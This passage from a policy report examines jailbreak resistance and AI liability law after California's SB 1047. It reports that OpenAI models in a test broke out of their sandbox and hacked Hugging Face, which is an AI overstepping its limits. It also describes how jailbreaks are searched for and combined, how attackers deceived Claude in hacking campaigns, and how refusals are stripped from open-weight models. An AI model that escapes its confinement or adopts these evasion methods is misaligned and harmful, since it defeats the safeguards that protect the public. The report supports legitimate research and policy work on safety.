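Weil's punitive damages could help here by charging the developer after a smaller accident, while it can still pay. But in an online discussion of the proposal, Weil conceded that developers might prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits but do little about the catastrophic risk. For example, a developer could fix the narrow jailbreaks behind common frauds and neglect a rare universal one. Weil would therefore allow these damages only where the cheapest way to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. A court would have to establish this from expert evidence. Ramakrishnan concludes that no liability rule is enough alone and that regulators need to check developers' precautions before a disaster.

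## Jailbreak resistance becomes measurable (2025 and 2026)

During the fight over SB 1047, neither side could show how much effort a safeguard adds for an attacker. Better evidence began to arrive in January 2025, four months after Newsom's veto, when researchers at Anthropic reported thousands of hours of attacks on a new defense. The UK government's testers timed their own attacks, and in July 2026 FAR.AI estimated what it would cost to jailbreak four leading models. Nobody found a model safe from every jailbreak, but some models were far harder to jailbreak than others.

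### Anthropic's classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set out to stop universal jailbreaks that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They were most worried about beginners, who need help with nearly every step and can't tell when an answer is wrong.

Their defense puts two safety classifiers around the model. The input classifier reads what the user sends. The output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it, and cuts it off if the score gets too high. This helps with the disguised requests that Wei and colleagues described in 2023, which refusal training never covered. Even if the model answers such a request, the output classifier may still detect that the answer is dangerous.

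The researchers trained both classifiers from a written list of rules, which they called a constitution. Its chemistry rules, for example, permit explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbid explaining how to purify restricted ones. A language model turned the rules into sample requests and answers, and the researchers varied these by translating and rewording them and adding known jailbreaks. If a new danger appears, a developer can change the rules and generate new samples.

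Anthropic then invited 405 people to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that the attackers spent about 4,700 hours, and very probably more than 3,000. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six with roughly the same detail. One person seemed to have succeeded, but had benefited from a software error that let some text through after the output classifier had flagged it.

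That prototype refused many harmless requests, so the team trained more practical classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, using rules about chemical weapons. They added these classifiers to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tested it with automated jailbreak attempts that had not been used in training. The model refused 14 percent of these attempts without the classifiers and more than 95 percent with them. In ordinary use, the classifiers raised the share of requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

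These impressive results come from two different systems. The version that withstood thousands of hours of human attacks refused too much, and the practical version was tested only against automated attacks. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Over about a week, four people got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

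An average refusal rate can also hide how much a safeguard obstructs the few customers who ask about pathogens. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* reports that Claude's restrictions later hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working on a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 advanced models since November 2023, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025) of the institute reported that his team had found universal jailbreaks for every model it tested. But in the most striking comparison, the time needed to find one rose from about 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by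 AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* puts the improvement at roughly 40-fold.

Seven hours is less than a working day, so these safeguards would not stop a well-funded group with its own experts. An amateur would probably need much longer and might lose their account before succeeding.

Davies credited the improvement to engineering work aimed at jailbreaks. The institute found only a weak relationship between models' scores on general capability tests and their resistance to jailbreaks. The R² was 0.097, which means that capability scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. This is evidence against the other obvious explanation, that more capable models are better at recognizing an attack.

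A weak correlation doesn't prove that effort made the difference, but Davies had other evidence consistent with that explanation. Finding a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A general rise in intelligence would not obviously make jailbreaks for biological misuse take thirty times as long to find, but developers have worked especially hard on safeguards against biological weapons.

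### The cost of finding a jailbreak

Timings like these depend on who does the attacking, which makes it hard to compare companies. FAR.AI instead tested every model with the same attacks. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software that could combine them in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,500 combinations on each model. The software picked 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

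The researchers used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Three automated graders judged each answer. An answer counted as a success if it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and included at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests in one domain. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on a few requests and dropped it if it failed on more than half of them.

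| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77 percent of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6 percent of the random ones. An expert would therefore have to try far fewer attacks than the random search did.

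The totals are less informative than they look. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), calls the 448 jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 distinct, but many of them combine the same few techniques, so one good fix might stop dozens at once.

The $58 is the cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For computer attacks alone, the average was $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would spend to find a single jailbreak and confirm that it was reliable, after allowing for near-duplicates. The estimates ranged from $102 for chemical weapons to $206 for computer attacks on Grok 4.5, and from $307 to $581 for the same two domains on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for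 comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

The researchers found no universal jailbreak on those models, so the $14,200 is a statistical minimum rather than a measured cost. If 3 in every 1,000 random attacks worked, the chance of trying 1,000 and finding none that worked would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The researchers could therefore be about 95 percent confident that working attacks were rarer than 3 in 1,000, and they converted this limit into a search cost. The minimum applies only to an attacker who searches the way they did.

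Biology was again the exception, since none of the attacks on Grok 4.5 was universal for it. FAR.AI was therefore wrong to suggest in its launch post that $58 was enough to get harmful information in every domain. Ten of the expert's attacks on the previous version, Grok 4.3, had been universal for biology. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3. The improvement in biology alone looks like the result of work on one kind of danger, as Davies's explanation would predict.

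FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand and found that the graders had counted 2.3 percent of the failed attacks as successes and missed 24 percent of the successful ones. In biology, they missed a third of the successful attacks. The true number of universal jailbreaks is therefore more likely to be above FAR.AI's count than below it.

### Jailbreaks the leaderboard missed

FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, because running them on this scale would have been too expensive. Those attacks can be the most effective against well-defended models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, for example, but *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* describes one that the UK institute's experts developed in six hours. It worked on every malicious request about computer attacks that OpenAI supplied for the test, according to Digital Watch's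 *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

The same thing happened with GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's safety report on the model, *GPT-5.6*, the company used more than 700,000 hours of graphics processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The UK institute still found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to Penligent, a security company that summarized the report. OpenAI blocked the known ones before release, and the institute expected further searching to turn up similar ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's zero on the leaderboard therefore means that it resisted a broad set of common attacks, but is weak evidence of how it would fare against experts with a day to work on it.

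Fable 5's result needs similar caution. FAR.AI tested the model only weeks after Anthropic had withdrawn it over one reported jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) also acknowledges FAR.AI's help in testing earlier versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic may therefore have been able to prepare for attacks like those on the leaderboard. Such preparation would still improve security, but it would make the result a poorer guide to how the model handles unfamiliar attacks.

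Models that do well on single requests can also fail in longer conversations. Researchers at the technology company Cisco got potentially dangerous answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation, Digital Trends reported in July 2026. These were not necessarily universal jailbreaks, so this doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result. But Conley and Chang (2026) found in *Proprietary Problems* that models ranked differently when Cisco tested them over several turns instead of one. FAR.AI's attacks included some prepared follow-up messages, but none that responded to the model's answers.

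In December 2026, the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which combines 17 tests. Many of its results concern problems other than misuse, such as prompt injection and cheating on tasks. The tests also showed that safeguards against chemical and biological requests weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica. This agrees with findings from Cisco and the UK institute, and suggests that a test with a fixed list of attacks will overstate most models' resistance to jailbreaks.

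FAR.AI also didn't check whether the forbidden answers were correct or how much they would help someone do harm. Timm and colleagues cite research in which jailbroken models from leading companies kept their abilities. They therefore doubt that measuring accuracy would change the comparison, though they had no direct evidence of this from their own tests.

The broad ranking has some independent support. F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the security company F5 ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last on its own security index. The *Jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* from the industry consortium MLCommons uses a different measure, the resilience gap, which is the share of a model's answers that are acceptable in normal use minus the share that are acceptable under attack. If 95 percent of answers are acceptable normally and 70 percent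 under attack, the gap is 25 points. A model that behaves badly even without an attack can have a small gap, so the number is useful only alongside the score in normal use.

### Attackers can choose another model

Suppose a criminal who wants help with explosives can use any of the four models that FAR.AI tested. The strong safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol will delay him, but he can then try Grok 4.5. He only needs to jailbreak whichever of the four models is easiest.

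Some people look for another model when one refuses. In May 2026, Claude refused to help a user draft a grant application for research intended to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The user, affiliated with a military research institute, then tried to reach less restricted models, according to Leong (2026) in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*.

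Switching models sets an attacker back only if the other model is less capable, and the capability gap among the leading companies has become small. In July 2026, the newest flagship models scored between about 38 and 53 percent on F5's capability index, but their security scores ranged from 16 to 93, according to F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026). A developer can still prevent a lot of misuse by guarding a model that is well ahead of the others in some dangerous skill, because an attacker can't get the same help elsewhere. If rival models are just as good, guarding it will mostly send attackers to them.

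Open-weight models make this problem worse. The UK institute found them about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones, according to Davies. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that attackers with little skill succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time in every domain against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from China. A public jailbreak for the previous version still worked unchanged. FAR.AI used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests for its leaderboard, along with the sample answers for grading.

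Someone who runs a private copy of a model can also cheaply retrain it to stop refusing, and doesn't have to use any classifier the developer recommends. The developer therefore can't enforce a defense like Anthropic's on private copies.

Open-weight models differ in how well they resist malicious prompts. F5 Labs reported in July 2026 that one had reached a security score that only closed models had achieved a few months earlier. In the same month, another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, came within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8 in capability but scored only about 47 out of 100 for security. Better resistance helps a business that wants to offer the model to its customers, but it provides little protection against a criminal who is willing to retrain the model.

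### Whether developers could comply

These measurements support one argument against SB 1047. The bill's early wording came close to requiring models that nobody could jailbreak, and every model the UK institute tested would have failed that requirement.

The bill that reached Newsom required reasonable care, and it is now much harder to argue that developers could do nothing useful about jailbreaks. FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 attacks on four commercial models, and two companies stopped all of them from becoming universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues attribute this to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, which Anthropic began deploying in May 2025 and OpenAI in July. The other two companies could have used methods their competitors had already described publicly.

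The measurements also help answer Ng's stronger objection, that a developer couldn't know which protections a jury would later consider appropriate. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard lists common jailbreak techniques. To meet it, a developer must make sure that no known or easily discovered version of these techniques reliably unlocks help with mass-casualty weapons or computer attacks. A developer can run such tests before release and keep the results. But the standard has no legal force, and Timm and colleagues warn that meeting it doesn't make a model secure. A jury could reasonably expect more of a developer whose model is unusually dangerous.

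Cost is a weaker objection for the companies SB 1047 would have covered. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, OpenAI's 700,000 hours of automated searching would cost $1.4 million, while the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The classifiers could cost much more to run for a popular service, since the 2025 version increased the computing needed for each answer by nearly a quarter. Smaller developers might struggle to pay for comparable work, though they could copy some of the published methods.

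Opponents had less reason to believe this in the summer of 2024, before Anthropic published its classifier results. Their argument is still strongest for open-weight models, because the defenses that worked best in these tests depend on the developer running the model.

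## How the laws passed after the veto treat jailbreaks (2025 and 2026)

Newsom signed another bill by Senator Wiener, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. In December, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and in March 2026 she signed a milder replacement that takes effect in January 2027. The European Union had adopted its AI Act before Newsom's veto, but it did not publish detailed guidance on the most advanced models until July 2025, and officials could not enforce the rules for those models until August 2026.

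None of these laws requires models to be impossible to jailbreak. They differ in whether they set any standard for safeguards and whether officials would hear about a jailbreak before it caused harm.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, first text | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must safeguards resist jailbreaks? | No set standard, but developers must follow their own published plans | Yes, enough to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm | As in California | Yes, they must be "sufficiently robust" |
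| Must developers test them? | They must publish their approach and a summary of results | Yes, and keep records that let others repeat the tests | As in California | Yes, with access for outside evaluators |
| Must they report a jailbreak before anyone is hurt? | No | Yes, if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | No | Not as a serious incident, but it may trigger a new risk assessment |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
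| Status | In force since January 2026 | Replaced in March 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Enforceable since August 2026 |

### SB 53 and the developer's own plan

Like SB 1047, SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what they do to reduce the risk, and how they use outsiders to check their precautions. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model.

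The law sets no minimum standard for any of this. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill much narrower than SB 1047 and noted that it only required developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law would apparently allow a framework that relies on refusal training alone and admits that attackers will sometimes get past it.

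A developer must, however, keep the commitments it publishes. Suppose its framework promises to run a classifier on every request about biological weapons, and the developer quietly switches the classifier off to save compute. California's attorney general could seek a penalty even if nobody had misused the model. If the classifier was running and an attacker got past it, the developer would owe no penalty under SB 53. The law also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer could violate it by denying that it knew of a dangerous universal jailbreak. The law exempts reasonable mistakes made in good faith.

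### What California would hear about

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognizes four kinds:

- Somebody accesses, alters or steals a model's parameters without permission, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A loss of control over a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behavior.

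A jailbreak that hasn't hurt anyone normally fits none of these. Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets accurate help with chemical weapons, and emails it to the developer. The researcher has only typed prompts, without touching the parameters. Nobody has been harmed, and the model hasn't deceived its developer, though the researcher may have deceived the model. The developer can lawfully keep the email to itself. The researcher could report the jailbreak to the state through the public portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, but Cal OES only has to review reports from developers.

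Some jailbreaks would go unreported even after serious harm. To count as catastrophic, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The water plant attack in the earlier example did $600 million of damage, which is below the threshold. If it had done $2 billion, the developer could still argue that a person had directed the model throughout. This argument gets weaker as agents do more of the work after a single instruction.

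The July 2025 draft analyzed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was broader. It covered models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", so a human attacker's involvement would not have ruled a case out. By September, legislators had removed help with cyberattacks from the definition, dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Even the July draft did not count a failed safeguard by itself as an incident.

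An OpenAI test in July 2026 showed how narrow the definition was. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the company's models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI tools. Nobody had jailbroken the models, since OpenAI had switched off their safety filters itself to measure their hacking skills. KQED reported that OpenAI did not have to tell California about the hack, because it had not killed or injured anyone and the law excluded that kind of test. The exclusion is narrower than KQED suggests, because it applies only to deception that a test was designed to bring out, and OpenAI had not told the models to leave the test environment. OpenAI could still have argued that the models broke through its controls without deceiving the company.

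SB 53 kept SB 1047's published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It dropped the duty of reasonable care, the ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk, the audits, the shutdown requirement and the original developer's responsibility for fine-tuned copies. It also dropped the duty to report a critical failure of safeguards even if no one had been hurt.

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 on one point. Both bills excuse information that is publicly available elsewhere, but SB 1047 accepted any other source except a covered model. SB 53 excludes all foundation models, including smaller general-purpose ones, so a developer can't excuse an answer just because a small open-weight model would give it too.

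SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, so victims can still sue for negligence. If a developer broke a promise in its framework, that could be useful evidence.

### New York's "intervening human actor"

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much closer to SB 1047. The original text, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required large developers to implement "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and banned them from releasing a model that would create such a risk. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from a crime the model committed without meaningful human intervention.

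Developers would have had 72 hours to report a critical failure of their controls, or unauthorized use of a model, if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The researcher's chemical weapons jailbreak could well have qualified.

The definition of critical harm also dealt with harm done by an "intervening human actor", such as a criminal with a jailbroken model. The harm counted as a result of the developer's activities only if all of the following were true:

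- Those activities were a substantial factor in causing the harm.
- The person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of them.
- The developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

Suppose a group jailbreaks a chatbot, uses it to help make a chemical weapon and injures 200 people. Whether the developer was a substantial factor would depend on how much the model helped. The model would have helped a lot if the group had no training and relied on it at every step, but only a little if a professional chemist had used it to check some arithmetic.

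Foreseeability would be harder to prove. Developers openly expect jailbreaks, but the clause required the misuse to be foreseeable as a *probable* consequence. A developer could argue that almost none of its millions of users will try to make a weapon. The state could answer that with so many users, somebody probably will. Section 449 of the *Restatement* is easier to satisfy, because a developer can be negligent over even a small chance of misuse if the potential harm is severe enough.

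Tests like FAR.AI's would be useful evidence of whether the developer could have prevented the jailbreak. The developer could have stopped it if the group used a common jailbreak that competing models resist, but would have a good defense if the group spent months inventing a technique that would have worked on every model on the market.

Apart from the uncertainty about "probable", this was a sensible way to divide responsibility, because a developer would have been held responsible only for attacks that reasonable precautions could have stopped or weakened. The clause would have mattered mainly when the state enforced the act, since the act gave victims no new right to sue.

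Critics disliked how much the act left to judgment. The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the attorney general would have extraordinary discretion to decide which risks were unreasonable. Hochul similarly wrote that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law before she and its sponsor reached a compromise.

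The compromise removed most of the provisions that concerned jailbreaks. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) repealed the original article and substituted one based on California's SB 53. It dropped the intervening-actor clause, the duty to implement appropriate safeguards and the ban on unreasonably risky releases, and it replaced the original list of incidents with California's four kinds. Developers can still argue, as they could under the first text, that another person was responsible for a harm, but the law no longer gives a test for judging that argument.

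New York did keep the 72-hour deadline (New York State Senate, *Section 1422*, 2026). It also requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how developers handle risks, while California requires only a description of how they approach them. The New York law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can require additional reports, possibly including reports of universal jailbreaks, although the law's examples don't mention them.

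### Europe's "sufficiently robust" safeguards

The AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must test them against attacks, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act itself focuses relatively little on malicious misuse. Most of the detail is in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

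The Code is voluntary. The European Commission offers developers who sign it less paperwork and more legal certainty, but following it does not conclusively prove that they have obeyed the Act. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

Unlike the American laws, the Code mentions jailbreaking. It requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and gives two examples of such pressure, jailbreaking and attacks that retrain the model. Developers must take into account how they release a model, so a developer that publishes the parameters has to consider how easily people could remove the model's refusals.

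Under the Code, a developer must also decide in advance how much risk it will accept, estimate the model's risk, and add a safety margin in case people get around the safeguards. Even if the safeguards in tests block 99 of 100 attempts to get help with a pathogen, the developer can't assume that they will keep doing so, because someone may find a jailbreak that nearly always works. If the risk is unacceptable with the margin included, the developer must fix the problem before going ahead, which may mean holding back or withdrawing the model.

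This duty is stronger than California's, but the developer has a lot of influence over what counts as acceptable. It writes its own criteria, though it has to justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that so much discretion could weaken the rules. The Code also doesn't specify how much robustness is enough, for example in hours of expert effort. The Act has the same problem in its rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act requires these systems to be robust against manipulation without defining "robust" in practical terms.

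The Code is much more specific about testing. Developers must generally give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and usually can't delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. This addresses part of Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint about the legal risks of looking for jailbreaks. But developers set the criteria for choosing these evaluators, so the protection may not extend to uninvited researchers.

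An unused jailbreak would not normally be a serious incident, because the Act defines serious incidents by the harm they cause. But the threshold for harm is far lower than in California. A single death can qualify, as can a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers must report such a disruption within two days, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. An attack on a European water plant could therefore be reportable even if it did much less than $1 billion of damage.

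The AI Office may also learn about weak safeguards earlier, because developers must send it a report before release. The report must describe the safeguards, their limitations, and the conditions under which the developer's reasons for releasing the model would no longer hold. Developers must also review their safety framework if they have reason to think the safeguards have become materially less effective. A universal jailbreak that a developer couldn't quickly fix might well require such a review.

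Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and restrict their availability, as Riegler and colleagues explain. It can also impose fines. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be 3 percent of turnover, or €600 million. Providers of older models have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

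These rules resemble SB 1047 more than SB 53 does, although Europe did not base them on it. They require developers, as SB 1047 would have, to weigh the remaining risk before release and put safeguards in place. SB 1047 would have judged those safeguards by what a reasonable developer would do, while the Code relies more on criteria that each developer sets and defends.

### Who is responsible for a retrained model

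In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission also set a rule of thumb for when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version. The modification must take more than a third of the computing used to train the original, so more than 10²⁵ operations if the original took 3 × 10²⁵.

SB 1047's drafters had tried a similar share, 25 percent, before choosing a fixed number of operations. Neither approach covers people who strip out a model's refusals, because that takes far too little training to come near the threshold. Someone who only types a jailbreak does no training and so never becomes a provider.

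The one-third rule works better for deciding who has to do the paperwork. A small company that adapts a model to answer questions about insurance shouldn't have to repeat the original developer's safety tests. But under the same rule, someone who retrains a model to remove its safeguards has none of a provider's duties. The Code partly compensates by requiring the original developer to consider such retraining before release. SB 53 has no comparable requirement. It treats a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself uses more than 10²⁶ operations, and it doesn't make the original developer responsible for altered copies.

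### Publishing a plan or achieving a result

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure. The first version of the RAISE Act also prohibited developers from releasing an unreasonably risky model, however hard they had tried to make it safe.

Safeguards are imperfect, which is a good argument for disclosure. A duty to publish eases Ng's worry about unpredictable juries, because a developer can easily tell whether it has complied. Disclosure also lets officials and competitors see what methods companies use, which should make it easier to set a standard later.

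But a law that penalizes only broken promises gives developers a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to fixing any universal jailbreak within two days and takes five has violated SB 53, while one that commits to responding "as appropriate" and takes a month has probably complied. Developers can also weaken their frameworks if they publish the change and a justification. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels. There is no evidence that disclosure laws caused this, but the laws don't prevent it.

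A duty of result would avoid this problem without demanding perfection, since "unreasonable risk" and "sufficiently robust" both leave room for some jailbreaks. Hochul's objection that such terms are too vague is more serious, though less so now that testers can measure how long a model resists attack. A regulator could require safeguards against biological misuse to withstand a set number of hours of expert attack, and raise the number as defenses improved. Developers might then prepare for the test and neglect other attacks, so the regulator would have to keep changing the test.

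The American laws are also flawed as disclosure laws, because they don't require developers to disclose jailbreaks. Lawmakers could fix this without choosing between the two approaches, by requiring developers to report universal jailbreaks that unlock help with mass-casualty weapons. Developers would not have to prevent any jailbreaks, but officials could warn other companies, whose models may be vulnerable to the same technique.

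A duty to report jailbreaks would have drawbacks. Officials could receive too many trivial reports, although the first RAISE text addressed this by requiring evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The duty could also give developers another reason not to look for jailbreaks. Confidentiality helps, and both states already exempt incident reports from public records laws. The Code's signatories also recognize that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Developers could still avoid reporting by not looking, so the duty would work best alongside a duty to test for jailbreaks, as in Europe.

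## Jailbroken models in real crimes and in court (2025 and 2026)

In 2025 and 2026, hackers used jailbroken models to break into companies and government agencies. The known consequences for the hackers were mostly closed accounts. Developers faced a growing number of lawsuits over suicides, shootings and sexualized pictures. Few of these involved skilled attacks on safeguards, and several plaintiffs said the model had simply done what its user asked. A developer has a much better argument for blaming the user if the user had to get past safeguards.

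### Two hacking campaigns that used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that was using Claude to break into organizations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

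Claude's refusal training failed because the attackers lied about who they were and what the work was for, and because each task looked legitimate on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in 2024 that the company hosting a model is better placed than the model to notice such misuse. They were partly right. The attackers sent thousands of requests, at times several per second, and this sustained activity eventually exposed them, but only after they had broken into some of their targets.

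Anthropic spent the next ten days tracing the operation, closing accounts as it found them, telling affected organizations and working with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks. Its report mentions no arrests or charges, and a government that sponsors hackers is unlikely to hand them over. Claude's errors may have protected some targets. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

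According to Check Point Research (2026), independent researchers disputed Anthropic's account because the company published none of the technical traces that would let others confirm it.

A later attack on the Mexican government left better evidence. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found records of the attacker's conversations with Claude while searching public sources for signs of hacking. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the attacker began in December 2025 and stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. According to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*, Gambit later found that a single attacker had breached nine agencies and that Claude had carried out about 75 percent of the remote commands.

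Claude at first flagged the attacker's instructions to delete logs as suspicious, since honest security testers document their work. The attacker kept trying until a jailbreak succeeded, and even then Claude refused some requests. Anthropic confirmed that the attacker had jailbroken Claude and banned the accounts.

Other parts of the story are in dispute. Gambit said the attacker also got useful advice from ChatGPT, while OpenAI said its tools had refused to help. Mexico's electoral institute and the state of Jalisco denied being breached. Gambit had a reason to want attention, since it published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. But Anthropic's confirmation supports the central claim. When the story broke in February 2026, nobody had publicly identified the attacker.

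A victim of the Mexican attack would have more evidence to use against Anthropic than a victim of the other one. An outside firm discovered the attack, and the transcript shows that Claude identified a warning sign before helping. Anthropic could answer that its safeguards forced the attacker to keep searching for a way through, and that no developer can stop every such search. A court would want to know how long the search took and whether Anthropic should have closed the account in that time.

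Closing accounts is the usual penalty. Anthropic has analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. A ban is only a small setback for a determined criminal, and it may penalize a victim instead. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists who stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

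The same report covers misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos models, which Anthropic attributes to their stronger safeguards. This is consistent with Fable 5's good result on FAR.AI's leaderboard. However, Fable 5 had been public only since June, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

### Microsoft sues the sellers of a bypass

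Stolen access keys were also central to the best-known lawsuit against people who bypass safeguards. Microsoft is a deployer because it sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. On December 19, 2024, it sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. According to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*, Microsoft accused them of using stolen credentials and custom software to get into the service and produce harmful content.

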